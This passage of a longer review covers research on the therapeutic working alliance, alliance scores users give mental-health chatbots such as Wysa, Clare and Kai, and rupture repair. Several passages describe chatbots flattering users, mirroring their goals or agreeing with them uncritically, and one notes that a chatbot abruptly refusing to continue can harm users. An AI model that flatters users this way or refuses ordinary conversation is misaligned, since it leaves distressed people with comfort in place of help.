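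Researchers usually hand out the questionnaire at the end of a session, most often one of the first five. According to CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory*, university counselling services also use it during treatment so that therapists can notice problems early. Therapists have their own version, with 10 or 12 items, and trained observers can rate recordings of sessions instead. Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents* that questionnaires are cheap, but some people rate everything highly or answer to be polite. Observers avoid that problem but cost much more, and they can't see what the client privately feels.

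Alliance scores tend to be high. In *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a pilot study of people with borderline personality disorder, clients averaged 5.5 on the older seven-point scale at the first assessment and 5.9 halfway through. Their therapists averaged between 5.2 and 5.4. The clients' first average was already three-quarters of the way up the scale, although unstable relationships are part of their diagnosis. Client and therapist ratings correlated at 0.52, which is only moderate agreement. Scores on the five-point and seven-point versions are not directly comparable, according to *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome Among In‐Patients*.

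The usual check on reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one item also agree with the others. In *A large-scale evaluation of therapeutic alliance and symptom trajectories*, alpha for the whole WAI-SR was 0.93 in one group of clients and 0.94 in another. Alpha can be lower for the separate scales. In *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic*, it was 0.76 for the bond, 0.80 for tasks and 0.66 for goals.

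A high alpha shows that the items correlate with each other, but not that they measure an alliance. *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties* (Paap, Karel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 66 studies of the inventory. According to the editorial *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research*, most of them lacked good evidence on whether its items cover the concept or form three scales. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) reports that alliance ratings correlate at 0.50 with ratings of the therapist's empathy and at 0.59 with ratings of genuineness. When one person fills in all of these forms, some of the correlation may come from a general liking for the therapist.

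### How strongly the alliance predicts outcome

The 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues covers 295 independent samples and more than 30,000 patients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. In face-to-face therapy, the average correlation between alliance and outcome was r = 0.278 (95 percent confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2 percent of the samples had a negative correlation. The average correlation in the previous version of the analysis, from 2011, was the same to three decimal places.

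Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance two measures share. The correlation between the alliance and outcome is 0.278, and 0.278² is about 0.08, so the alliance accounts for about 8 percent of the differences in how patients fare. Other factors and measurement error account for the rest.

Eight percent sounds small, so researchers often convert the correlation into success rates of 50 percent plus or minus r/2. If half of 200 patients recover, this method puts the number of recoveries at about 64 among the 100 patients with the better alliances and 36 among the other 100. It treats alliance and recovery as yes-or-no, which makes the gap look larger. If both vary by degree along bell curves, and we split each at its median, the rates are 1/2 ± arcsin(r)/π, or 59 and 41 percent. By either method, many patients do badly despite a good alliance or well despite a poor one.

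The correlation differed between some groups of studies but not others. The group averages come from a model that adjusts for overlap between results from the same study, so they are slightly lower than the headline figure.

| Comparison | Average correlation with outcome | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of alliance rating | Sessions 1–5: 0.22; middle: 0.21; near the end: 0.30 | Yes |
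| Diagnosis | Substance use: 0.14; eating disorders: 0.15; depression: 0.26; borderline personality disorder: 0.32 | Yes |
| Outcome measured | Risk behaviour: 0.17; dropout: 0.18; Beck Depression Inventory: 0.28 | Yes |
| Type of therapy | Cognitive behavioural: 0.20; psychodynamic: 0.24; humanistic: 0.26; interpersonal: 0.28 | No |
| Who rated the alliance | Clients: 0.25; therapists: 0.22; observers: 0.22 | Borderline |
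| Study design | Randomised trials: 0.24; other designs: 0.25 | No |

Near the end of therapy, patients already know whether they feel better, so early alliance ratings are a fairer test of prediction. Their correlation with outcome is 0.22, or about 5 percent of the variance. It is unclear why the correlations for dropout and risk behaviour are lower. The alliance may predict what people do less well than what they write on questionnaires, or the difference may arise because these outcomes came almost entirely from studies of substance use, where the correlation was low anyway.

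The correlation was almost the same (r = 0.275) across 23 samples totalling 1,178 clients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone. In *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders*, Probst, Berger and Flückiger (2019) analysed what is evidently the same set of studies and found a correlation of 0.252. In their analysis, the task scale predicted outcome better (0.28) than the bond scale (0.16).

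*The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024), a later meta-analysis of therapy by video or phone, found a weaker correlation of 0.15, or about 2 percent of variance, across 34 samples with 4,862 participants. Perhaps the therapist has less influence at a distance. Whatever the reason, the close match between 0.278 and 0.275 is no longer enough to settle whether distance matters. These results also don't cover chatbots, because therapy by phone or video involves a human therapist, and most internet-based programs have one who guides the client.

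### Feeling better first

Suppose a woman starts therapy and an antidepressant in the same week. By the third session the antidepressant is working and she is sleeping again. She is grateful to her therapist and rates their alliance highly on the WAI-SR, and two months later she has recovered. Her early alliance score predicted her recovery, but the antidepressant caused both the high score and the recovery.

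DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, made this problem the centre of the sceptics' case. They asked why alliances differ from one patient to the next and named four possible sources besides measurement error: the therapist, the patient, the match between them, and improvement that has already happened. If some therapists are better at forming alliances and their patients recover more often for that reason, the alliance is a cause, and clinics should hire or train therapists accordingly. But some patients may get on well with any therapist and would recover with any therapist. The correlation would then help clinics choose patients but wouldn't help them treat the others.

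One reply is to adjust for how ill patients were at the start and how much they had improved by the time they rated the alliance. Sixty-six studies in the 2018 meta-analysis reported the correlation both with and without adjustments of this kind. With adjustment, it fell from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Severity at intake is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation. But adjustment only accounts for what researchers measured, so in the example, someone would have had to ask about the tablets.

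Comparing patients with themselves is a better method than comparing them with each other. In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) obtained session-by-session results for 5,350 patients from 17 datasets in nine countries and reanalysed them in the same way. They tested whether sessions in which a patient's alliance was better than usual came before weeks in which that patient's symptoms were milder than usual. Because each patient is compared with their own average, a cheerful person who likes every therapist and recovers quickly cannot produce this pattern.

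During the first seven sessions, the alliance predicted later symptoms and symptoms predicted the later alliance. When a patient's alliance was one standard deviation above her own average, her symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for her previous symptoms. When her symptoms at the start of a session were one standard deviation worse than usual, she rated the alliance at the end of it 0.148 standard deviations lower. The second effect is more than twice as large, which appears to favour sceptics who think the alliance results from improvement, but comparing the sizes is risky because the first effect spans about a week and the second about 50 minutes.

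The researchers describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance eases symptoms and milder symptoms improve the alliance. On their average figures, this spiral is weak. Multiplying the two effects (0.065 × 0.148) shows that a rise of one standard deviation in alliance leads, through milder symptoms, to a further rise of about 0.01 standard deviations a session later. The link from alliance to symptoms was stronger in patients who generally had good alliances and weaker in those with severe symptoms, so the spiral may help the patients in greatest need less than it helps others.

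### Some therapists do better than others

If the alliance helps patients, therapists who form better alliances should have better results. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, tested for the therapist's contribution indirectly, using 152 studies and 827 effect sizes. They calculated the number of patients per therapist in each study. Differences between therapists can contribute a good deal to the correlation between alliance and outcome when 20 therapists treat two patients each, but nothing when one therapist treats all 40. If the correlation depended only on the patients, it should be much the same in both kinds of study.

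The ratio of patients to therapists still predicted the size of the correlation between alliance and outcome after the researchers controlled for who rated each, the research design, the alliance measure and whether patients had personality disorders. They took this as evidence that the therapist matters. The evidence is indirect, because studies with one therapist may differ from studies with twenty in ways nobody recorded, but it counts against the idea that good alliances are merely a sign of good patients.

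Researchers know less about what these therapists do. Far fewer studies have examined what produces a good alliance than what follows from one, according to *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025). *Influence of Therapist Attachment Style on the Working Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy* (Marín‐Cavestany, De la Cruz and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 studies and found that therapists who were more anxious about relationships reported poorer alliances (r = −0.31). The link was consistent only when therapists did the rating, so anxious therapists may have worse alliances or may only perceive them as worse.

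### What the sceptics still have

Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) accept that changes in the alliance may come before changes in symptoms, but they argue that timing is only one criterion for causation and that something unmeasured could still drive both. For example, a patient whose landlord withdraws an eviction notice may find her therapist more helpful the next day and sleep better the following week. Comparing her with herself over time doesn't rule out this explanation, because it controls only for stable traits, and the eviction notice isn't one.

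Only an experiment could rule out such cases. Flückiger and colleagues consider a direct experiment impossible because it would be unethical to assign patients to a bad alliance. Cuijpers and colleagues think one would be difficult but feasible if both groups get decent care. They describe a design in which some therapists keep the alliance steady while others work to strengthen it. In Metapsy's *Is the therapeutic alliance the most important part of therapy?*, Cuijpers concludes that the evidence isn't yet strong enough to call the alliance a cause. He still advises therapists to build a good relationship and to apply their techniques as well as they can.

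The sceptics also argue that those techniques contribute something beyond a caring relationship. DeRubeis and colleagues list four conditions in which one treatment has repeatedly worked better than a plausible rival, among them obsessive-compulsive disorder and panic disorder. In post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, patients who confronted their traumatic memories in exposure therapy had fewer symptoms at follow-up than patients who received supportive counselling, which also offers a caring relationship.

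This is a strong argument against the view that the alliance accounts for all of therapy's benefit, but few of the alliance's defenders need to claim that much. Castonguay and Grosse Holtforth (2005) replied that the label "nonspecific" confuses the issue, because clinicians have long used it for interpersonal factors that they regard as secondary to technique. Bordin's definition also makes the alliance hard to separate from technique. When a patient who fears contamination agrees to touch a door handle and not wash her hands, she has agreed on a task, which is part of the alliance. That task is also exposure therapy, which can't work if she refuses to do it.

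Two newer studies show that results can depend heavily on who completes each questionnaire. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines for eight to ten sessions. A person's alliance rating mainly predicted that same person's view of the next session's quality. The evidence linking alliance ratings to clinical severity or overall improvement was weaker. *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress* examined webcam treatment for internet use disorders. Higher alliance ratings were associated with milder symptoms only when therapists did the rating. Patients with worse symptoms tended to rate the alliance higher, though this could be due to chance. The paper also suggests that the Helping Alliance Questionnaire, which it used, may partly measure improvement itself.

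The alliance probably contributes to recovery, since the session-by-session results and the therapist effects both suggest that it does and have different weaknesses. Its causal share is likely less than 8 percent of the variance, because early improvement and people's habits when filling in forms must account for some of the correlation.

### Predictions for chatbots

If chatbots work like therapists in this respect, a user's alliance rating in the first week or two should correlate with later improvement at around 0.2. The correlation will probably be lower among users of a single chatbot, because thousands of them in effect share one therapist, so differences between therapists can't contribute to it. The remaining correlation will come mostly from differences between users and from how the model adapts to each of them. Pooling users of several quite different models should restore some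 of the lost correlation.

Studies will have to be fairly large to detect these correlations. Detecting a correlation of 0.22 with 80 percent power takes about 160 users, and detecting the 0.15 found in teletherapy takes about 350. A study with 50 users would miss a true correlation of 0.22 about two times in three.

Agreement on tasks and goals should matter as well as the bond, and the internet studies suggest that tasks may matter more. Some of that advantage could come from task items about whether the work is helping, so a careful study would also test the scale without those items. The prediction is clearest for therapy chatbots, which have built-in goals and tasks. Users of a companion app may rate the bond very highly but not know how to answer an item about goals, in which case their bond scores should predict little about their mental health. With a general-purpose assistant, answers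 about goals and tasks will depend on which conversation the user has in mind. A user might agree fully with the assistant about how to word a letter to his landlord but never have discussed what he wants to change about his quarrels with his brother.

Flückiger and colleagues conclude that a strong alliance often comes from negotiation and does not require the therapist to accept whatever the client proposes. They quote a fifth session of cognitive behavioural therapy in which a man with generalised anxiety tells his therapist that he trusts him as the expert, then calls the diary he is supposed to keep "damned silly stuff". The bond seems fine, but the man objects to the task. The therapist asks what is silly about the diary, without dropping it or insisting on it, and learns that the man is afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to and unsure whether to discuss the diary with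 his wife. A sycophantic model might have agreed at once that diaries are tedious and offered something easier, and the man might well have rated it higher that evening.

A high alliance score should not count as evidence of benefit by itself, because human therapists routinely score near the top of the scale, even with patients who don't recover. A correlation between alliance and improvement among one chatbot's users also doesn't show that a second chatbot with a higher average score helps people more. Supportive counselling, for example, could be warmer than exposure therapy and still leave patients with more symptoms. To find out which chatbot helps more, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the chatbots and measure the symptoms.

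## Alliance scores that users give chatbots

To measure the alliance between a user and a chatbot, researchers usually use the WAI-SR and replace "my therapist" with the chatbot's name. Users then rate statements such as "I believe Wysa likes me" from 1 to 5. Most average scores fall between 3.3 and 3.8, and several papers conclude that people bond with chatbots about as strongly as patients do with therapists, but that conclusion depends heavily on which users answered and when.

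### Woebot and Wysa

The largest set of ratings comes from Woebot. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Woebot Health, analysed records of adults who signed up between November 2019 and August 2020 and rated Woebot three to five days later. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, report an average bond score of 3.8 across the study's 36,070 users. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports the same bond score for chatbot users but only 3.36 for the whole questionnaire, apparently from the same data. The "human-level bonds" in the Woebot paper's title therefore refer to only one of the questionnaire's three scales, and its score was higher than the overall score.

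Wysa's first large study came a year later. In December 2021, Beatty, Malik and colleagues invited 67,215 people who had just installed the app to take part (*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, 2022). The final sample was 1,205 people who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and completed the questionnaires within five days of installing. They gave Wysa an average alliance score of 3.64. Three days later, 226 of them answered again and averaged 3.75. The team, which included Wysa staff, wrote in the abstract that scores improved over time, but its tests found no significant difference.

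The averages for single items are more informative than the total. Users agreed most strongly that "Wysa and I respect each other" (4.40), perhaps only because the program had never been rude to them. They agreed least that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change (2.92). Wysa scored highest on the bond (3.98) and lowest on tasks (3.33), and Beatty and colleagues compared only the bond score with scores from human therapy. In the internet-based programs that Probst and colleagues analysed, task scores predicted recovery better than bond scores did, so Wysa's highest score may be the least useful for predicting recovery.

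Neither Woebot nor Wysa composed its own replies in those years. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, describes both as mostly following predefined paths, with Woebot's users picking their answers from a list. Wysa chose its replies from sentences its makers had written in advance, yet some people wrote to it as they might write to a friend. Beatty and colleagues searched conversations for telling phrases and found one user who wrote, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems," which is nearly word for word what Colin typed.

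### Chatbots built on language models

Newer systems, which generate their replies, don't score much higher. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, in a four-week randomised trial published in 2025. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, reports that Therabot's users averaged about 3.6 on the WAI-SR and calls this score moderate. Beatty and colleagues called Wysa's nearly identical score of 3.64 comparable to face-to-face psychotherapy.

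Clare is a chatbot that people can phone or text. It combines a fine-tuned Llama model with rules that match exercises to the user's complaint. Schäfer and colleagues recruited its users through advertisements on social media and Google between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the 527 people who completed the first survey, 348 rated the alliance three to five days later, giving it an average score of 3.76. At least one author was affiliated with the company that developed Clare.

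The same researchers, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), then tried to follow these users for eight weeks. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, they report that 53 of the 348 were still using Clare and answering questionnaires at four weeks, and 21 at eight. Among the 53, the average alliance score rose from 3.20 to 3.40, an increase that could be due to chance. Among the 21, it rose from 2.91 to 3.34.

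The evidence for general-purpose assistants is newer and more limited. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts (2026) surveyed 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public in Belgium who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most people in both groups used ChatGPT. They completed the Digital Working Alliance Inventory, which has six items scored from 1 to 7, so totals range from 6 to 42. The students averaged 26.4 and the public 29.1. Bernaerts did not tell respondents to think of one particular chatbot, so some may have been rating ChatGPT and Gemini together.

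The largest trial used another scale. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks with a platform called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy, or to a waiting list. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, the students who used Kai rated it on 15 items adapted from a scale for rating counsellors.

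The last column of the table shows where each average falls between the lowest possible score (0 percent) and the highest (100 percent). This allows a rough comparison between scales, though their items differ.

| Chatbot | Source | Who rated it | When | Average | Position on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Darcy and colleagues | 36,070 users | Days 3–5 | 3.8 of 5 (bond only) | 70% |
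| Wysa | Beatty and colleagues | 1,205 users with symptoms | Days 1–5 | 3.64 of 5 | 66% |
| Wysa | Beatty and colleagues | 226 who answered again | 3 days later | 3.75 of 5 | 69% |
| Therabot | Heinz and colleagues | Trial participants | Four-week trial | About 3.6 of 5 | 65% |
| Clare | Schäfer and colleagues | 348 users | Days 3–5 | 3.76 of 5 | 69% |
| Clare | Schäfer and colleagues | 53 who stayed | Week 4 | 3.40 of 5 | 60% |
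| Clare | Schäfer and colleagues | 21 who stayed | Week 8 | 3.34 of 5 | 59% |
| Mostly ChatGPT | Bernaerts | 73 students | Single survey | 26.4 of 42 | 57% |
| Mostly ChatGPT | Bernaerts | 266 members of the public | Single survey | 29.1 of 42 | 64% |

The table includes no companion apps, and of the 276 members of the public in the Belgian survey, only seven used Replika and two used Character.AI. These data therefore don't test the prediction that companion apps will score high on the bond while their users find the items about goals confusing.

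### What may inflate the scores

People who dislike a chatbot can delete it before anyone asks them to rate it. The 1,205 people who rated Wysa were fewer than 2 percent of those invited. Some of the others didn't qualify because they had no symptoms, but most of them probably never answered, and they probably liked Wysa less than the people who answered.

Clare's figures show that this bias can also run in the opposite direction. The 348 early raters averaged 3.76, but the 53 who were still there at four weeks had averaged only 3.20 in that early rating. The 295 who dropped out must therefore have averaged about 3.86, nearly a full standard deviation higher than those who stayed.

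One explanation is that distressed people rated Clare highly and also dropped out sooner. In the 2025 paper, alliance scores correlated with anxiety and depression (0.37) and with loneliness (0.25), and people who dropped out were more distressed. Another explanation is that some respondents give high ratings on every questionnaire. That could explain why alliance scores also correlated slightly with satisfaction with life (0.10), which would be odd if only unhappy people bonded with Clare. Whatever the reason, a high score in the first week did not mean that a user would come back.

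Timing is also a problem, because users could rate Clare after only an introductory call of about three to six minutes. One WAI-SR item is about whether the two parties have a good understanding of which changes would be good for the client. A therapist's patient usually has at least one full session before answering it. Early ratings may reflect novelty or hope, and use of Clare did fall quickly, from an average of 1.8 calls in the first week to 0.4 in the fourth, even among people who stayed. But their alliance scores didn't fall, so novelty alone can't explain the ratings.

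Psychologists wrote the items on alliance questionnaires for therapy between two people. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, which tested the Polish therapy chatbot Fido, found the goal and task items less relevant because Fido sets neither goals nor tasks, and therefore reported the bond separately. Users can still answer such items even when they don't fit the chatbot. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people rated their alliance with a chatbot 0.83 standard deviations higher than other people rated theirs with self-help reading. That difference would put the average chatbot user above about 80 percent of the readers. The result favours chatbots, but it also shows that people will rate their alliance even with reading material, so part of any score is presumably satisfaction with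 something useful.

The comparisons with human therapy are weaker still because they use scores from other studies. Beatty and colleagues compared Wysa's bond score of 3.98 with 4.00 from 88 outpatients, 3.80 from 26 people in group therapy and 3.60 from 24 patients with depression, without a statistical test. The outpatients had attended several sessions, while Wysa's users had spent up to five days with an app they had chosen themselves. Clare's users were also unusual, as 86 percent counted as lonely and 36 percent said one reason they used it was to avoid the embarrassment of talking to a human. People who would rather not talk to a therapist may well rate a chatbot generously.

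Several of these papers also count a bond score of at least 3.45 as "high", a cut-off taken from research on group therapy. This cut-off is low, since about three-quarters of the 88 outpatients would meet it if their scores followed a bell curve with their mean of 4.00 and standard deviation of 0.78. A chatbot average that meets it therefore shows little more than that the bond is not unusually weak by the standards of ordinary therapy.

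A better comparison would randomly assign people to a therapist or a chatbot and give both groups the same alliance questionnaire at the same time. The Kai trial came close because it included a group with human therapists, but its alliance analysis covers only the students who used Kai.

### Whether the scores predict improvement

In human therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome averages 0.278, or 0.22 when patients rate the alliance early. If the scores users give chatbots measure something similar, they should also predict who gets better. Very few studies have tested this, and the Kai trial is by far the largest.

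After twelve weeks, students who used Kai had improved by about 2.2 points more on an anxiety questionnaire than those in group therapy or on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better against anxiety than waiting, which makes it a weak comparison. Depression improved more with Kai than on the waiting list, while symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

Shoshani and colleagues then used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions at once, to examine how the alliance was related to engagement and symptoms. Students who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher were 0.31 standard deviations more engaged with Kai. The abstract also gives a coefficient of −0.58 for alliance and symptom improvement, where the minus sign means fewer symptoms. ReachMD instead describes −0.58 as the link between *engagement* and symptoms,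 and says the alliance helps only indirectly, by keeping students engaged.

The two accounts lead to very different conclusions. If −0.58 links the alliance directly to symptoms, the connection is about twice as strong as the average in human therapy. If ReachMD is right, the effect of the alliance is the product of the two steps:

0.31 × (−0.58) ≈ −0.18

That is slightly weaker than the 0.22 for early ratings in human therapy, though the comparison is only approximate because path coefficients aren't plain correlations. The smaller figure is still easier to believe than a direct link of 0.58, which would be far above the average for any kind of therapy or patient in the human research.

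Even the smaller figure may not be an effect of the alliance. Shoshani and colleagues randomised students to Kai but didn't randomise the quality of their alliance with it, so something unmeasured could explain both the ratings and the improvement, as it could in human therapy. The trial also can't show what a chatbot does alone. Its lead author told PsyPost that conversation is only one layer of Kai, and a university press release on EurekAlert! mentions a human support team that is available around the clock. She is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to ConsultantLive, so a replication by people without a stake in the product would be valuable.

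The Clare follow-up found no clear link between alliance and symptoms. Among the 53 users at four weeks, no correlation between alliance and depression, anxiety, loneliness or social anxiety was larger than 0.20 in either direction. These correlations do not test whether an early rating predicted later change. The sample is also too small to rule out a correlation as large as the early figure for human therapy, since with 53 people even an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.27.

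Evidence on engagement, the middle step in ReachMD's account, is contradictory. In Bernaerts's survey, people who reported a stronger alliance used chatbots more often (correlations of 0.36 for students and 0.26 for the public). Students who reported a stronger alliance also had longer conversations, but the public did not show this pattern. Among Clare's users, however, those who sent more messages rated the alliance lower (correlations between −0.28 and −0.36), which does not fit the idea that a strong alliance helps people by keeping them in conversation. Perhaps some of them had to write more because Clare kept misunderstanding them.

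Outside chatbots, Malouin-Lachance and colleagues cite work by Goldberg and colleagues in which alliance with an unguided smartphone app predicted both use of the app and falling distress. The 2025 paper on Clare reports that some studies of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy have found a link between alliance and outcome and others have not. The Belgian survey did not measure clinical outcomes, so whether alliance predicts them for ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants remains an open question.

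A link of about the human size would fit most of these results, and so would a much weaker one.

### Whether to call it an alliance

Some researchers think that the alliance with chatbots was being measured before the concept was clear. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues reviewed 28 studies to identify what a digital therapeutic alliance might consist of. They kept Bordin's goals, tasks and bond, and added user engagement and factors that help or hinder the relationship. They tentatively conclude that such an alliance exists.

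The review supports that answer less than its size suggests. Only 12 of the 28 studies concern AI chatbots, and some of the others involve human therapists, so users in those studies may have agreed on goals with a therapist rather than with software. The definition of alliance also includes engagement. If using a chatbot a lot is part of having an alliance with it, nobody can test whether the alliance makes people use it more.

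Xu asked 26 university students to keep diaries while they used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, and did not use a standard alliance scale. Eighteen students formed some connection with at least one chatbot, although for several it was only a "light bond". The connection depended heavily on whether the chatbot's manner suited the student. Woebot tends to lead the conversation and Wysa tends to follow, and some students wanted to lead while others wanted guidance. These differences resemble the match between patient and therapist that DeRubeis and colleagues named as one source of the human alliance. They also suggest that a chatbot's average score leaves out a good deal about whom it suits.

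Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) argue in *From Alliance to Nexus* that "alliance" is the wrong word for what current chatbots offer. They point out that a good relationship in therapy includes friction. A therapist questions the client's beliefs, the client objects, and their bond helps them get through the disagreement. Chatbots tend to flatter and agree instead. When a user and a sycophantic chatbot share a goal, the chatbot may only be repeating the user's own goal, which Cadena and colleagues call goal mirroring. They describe the bond in such cases as perceived alignment.

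Cadena and colleagues propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus", with three levels. At the informational level, a chatbot supplies facts or instructions, such as a list of symptoms. At the supportive level, it sympathises and asks follow-up questions but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it challenges the user, draws on the user's history and renegotiates goals when something goes wrong. Suppose a woman writes that she hasn't slept well since her divorce and fears that everyone is sick of her. A supportive chatbot would comfort her and offer general advice. A transformational one would ask about the divorce, her earlier relationships and the people around her now, and work out a plan with her. Cadena and colleagues place every current system at one of the first two levels and would use alliance scales only at the third, where the exchange becomes reciprocal.

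They are right that the scores have a weakness. A user can truthfully give the top rating to "Wysa and I agree on what is important for me to work on" whether they reached that agreement through discussion or the chatbot only repeated what the user said, and the total score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Their remedy is too strict, though. They hold that genuine agreement requires some earlier challenge or disagreement, but the man with the new knee could agree to forty bends a day the first time his physiotherapist suggested it. They also require a system at the third level to work without human supervision, yet trainee therapists routinely form alliances under supervision. And how often a model challenges its users depends partly on its training and instructions, so a single verdict on all current systems is likely to become outdated. Scoring conversations for challenge and negotiation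 would be more useful. If Cadena and colleagues are right, users' alliance ratings should predict improvement when chatbots sometimes disagree with them, but hardly at all when chatbots never do.

Their critics can reply that a perceived alliance may be all that a user needs. Alliance scores in human therapy also measure perceptions, and in the 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, clients' ratings predicted outcome at least as well as therapists' ratings did. A client can't see what her therapist privately thinks of her, but if she trusts him enough to keep a panic diary, the diary may help her even if he dislikes her. A user who trusts a chatbot enough to practise a breathing exercise could benefit in the same way, whether or not the chatbot cares about her. In the Kai trial, alliance was linked to fewer symptoms indirectly, through engagement, as we would expect if the critics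 are right.

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, accept part of this. They distinguish feeling supported and having fewer symptoms from lasting change in how people understand themselves and others. They call much of what chatbots do "structured mirroring". If a user is overwhelmed by her mother's decline, for example, the chatbot restates her fear more clearly and asks which part is hardest. This can calm her and help her think, but it doesn't offer a view from outside her own story. They allow that feeling supported may still lead to deeper change if it prompts her to reflect or seek help, though they doubt the chatbot would be enough by itself.

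How much a perceived alliance helps probably depends on what the user needs. Someone learning to sleep better may mostly need to trust the program and do the exercises. Colin's quarrel with his brother is harder. He could give a chatbot 5 out of 5 on every item while it agreed with him every night that his brother never listens, which might not help him resolve the quarrel.

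## Ruptures and their repair, by therapists and by language models

A chatbot that agrees with Colin every night will rarely fall out with him, but therapists and patients do fall out, and researchers have studied what happens next since about 1990. They call a strain or breakdown in the alliance a rupture. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) uses the term even for minor tensions that patient and therapist barely notice. In a repair, the two people notice the rupture, work through it and resume their collaboration.

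A rupture can occur in any of Bordin's three components of the alliance. Safran and colleagues give an example of a disagreement about goals, in which a patient wants immediate relief from panic while the therapist is aiming for insight. In a disagreement about tasks, another patient wants to make sense of her history, but her therapist prefers practical work on the present. The bond weakens when a patient feels patronised.

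### Pulling back and pushing against

In a withdrawal rupture, the patient moves away from the therapist or the work, perhaps by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing without meaning it. Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old with depression and a history of domineering boyfriends. Her therapist told her he had noticed that he kept asking her questions to keep the sessions running smoothly. Liz replied, "I don't know . . . what do you think?", which sounds cooperative but leaves the work to him.

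In a confrontation rupture, the patient moves against the therapist or the work of therapy. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) describes a young woman who arrived excited because the singer M.I.A. had raised her middle finger during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist hadn't heard about it, and the woman said, "You just don't care about the things that matter… to me."

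Muran explains both forms as a conflict between the need to act on one's own wishes and the need for closeness. Liz protects the relationship and gives up her wishes, while the M.I.A. fan does the reverse. People also switch between the two forms. Minutes after her outburst, the fan went quiet and worried about how the therapist would take it.

Therapists cause ruptures too. *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (Muran, 2022) defines withdrawal to include a therapist shutting down or avoiding the work. A chatbot's abrupt refusal to continue a conversation would fit this definition, and it can itself do harm.

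Estimates of how common ruptures are depend on who reports them. In one study of patients with personality disorders, 37 percent of patients and 56 percent of therapists reported a rupture in the first six sessions. In another study, five patients reported ruptures in 42 percent of their 151 sessions, while judges reading the transcripts found signs of them in 77 percent. The patients' reports were not significantly associated with the judges' findings. According to Muran, observers using one common coding system found withdrawal in every session they rated and confrontation in 91 percent.

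Patients may not notice a rupture or may not want to mention it. The alliance scores for chatbots all come from users, who could fail to report a good deal of strain for the same reasons.

### How a repair proceeds

Jeremy Safran and Muran developed a model of repair in the 1990s by studying sessions in detail. Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, who built this model into a simulator, describe its stages roughly as follows:

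1. The therapist stops the task, or stops defending it, and draws attention to what has just happened between them.
2. The patient begins to say what was wrong, often with a hedge such as "maybe it was a bit much".
3. Just before saying it outright, the patient backs off. A withdrawn patient says it's fine, and an angry one goes back to blaming. The therapist treats this as an expected part of the process and talks about the backing off.
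4. A withdrawn patient says directly what they disliked or what they want instead. An angry patient reveals the hurt or need behind the complaint.

The M.I.A. fan went through most of this. When the therapist first tried to understand, she cut him off with a firm "no!" After an anxious silence, he told her he was hesitant to say anything. He saw her pull back and asked about it, and she said she was afraid he would reject her for speaking so strongly. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her and later returned to that disappointment. She then told him that he sometimes failed to take seriously what was important to her, and that she both wanted and feared to be "an empowered woman".

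Muran calls this technique metacommunication, which means talking about the conversation while it is happening. Liz's therapist used it when he said that each of them was asking the other to take the lead. She answered that he was the doctor. In the next session she began, without prompting, to talk about the men she had submitted to.

Many repairs are much simpler. The therapist explains why a task is useful, clears up a misunderstanding or changes the task, and the work resumes.

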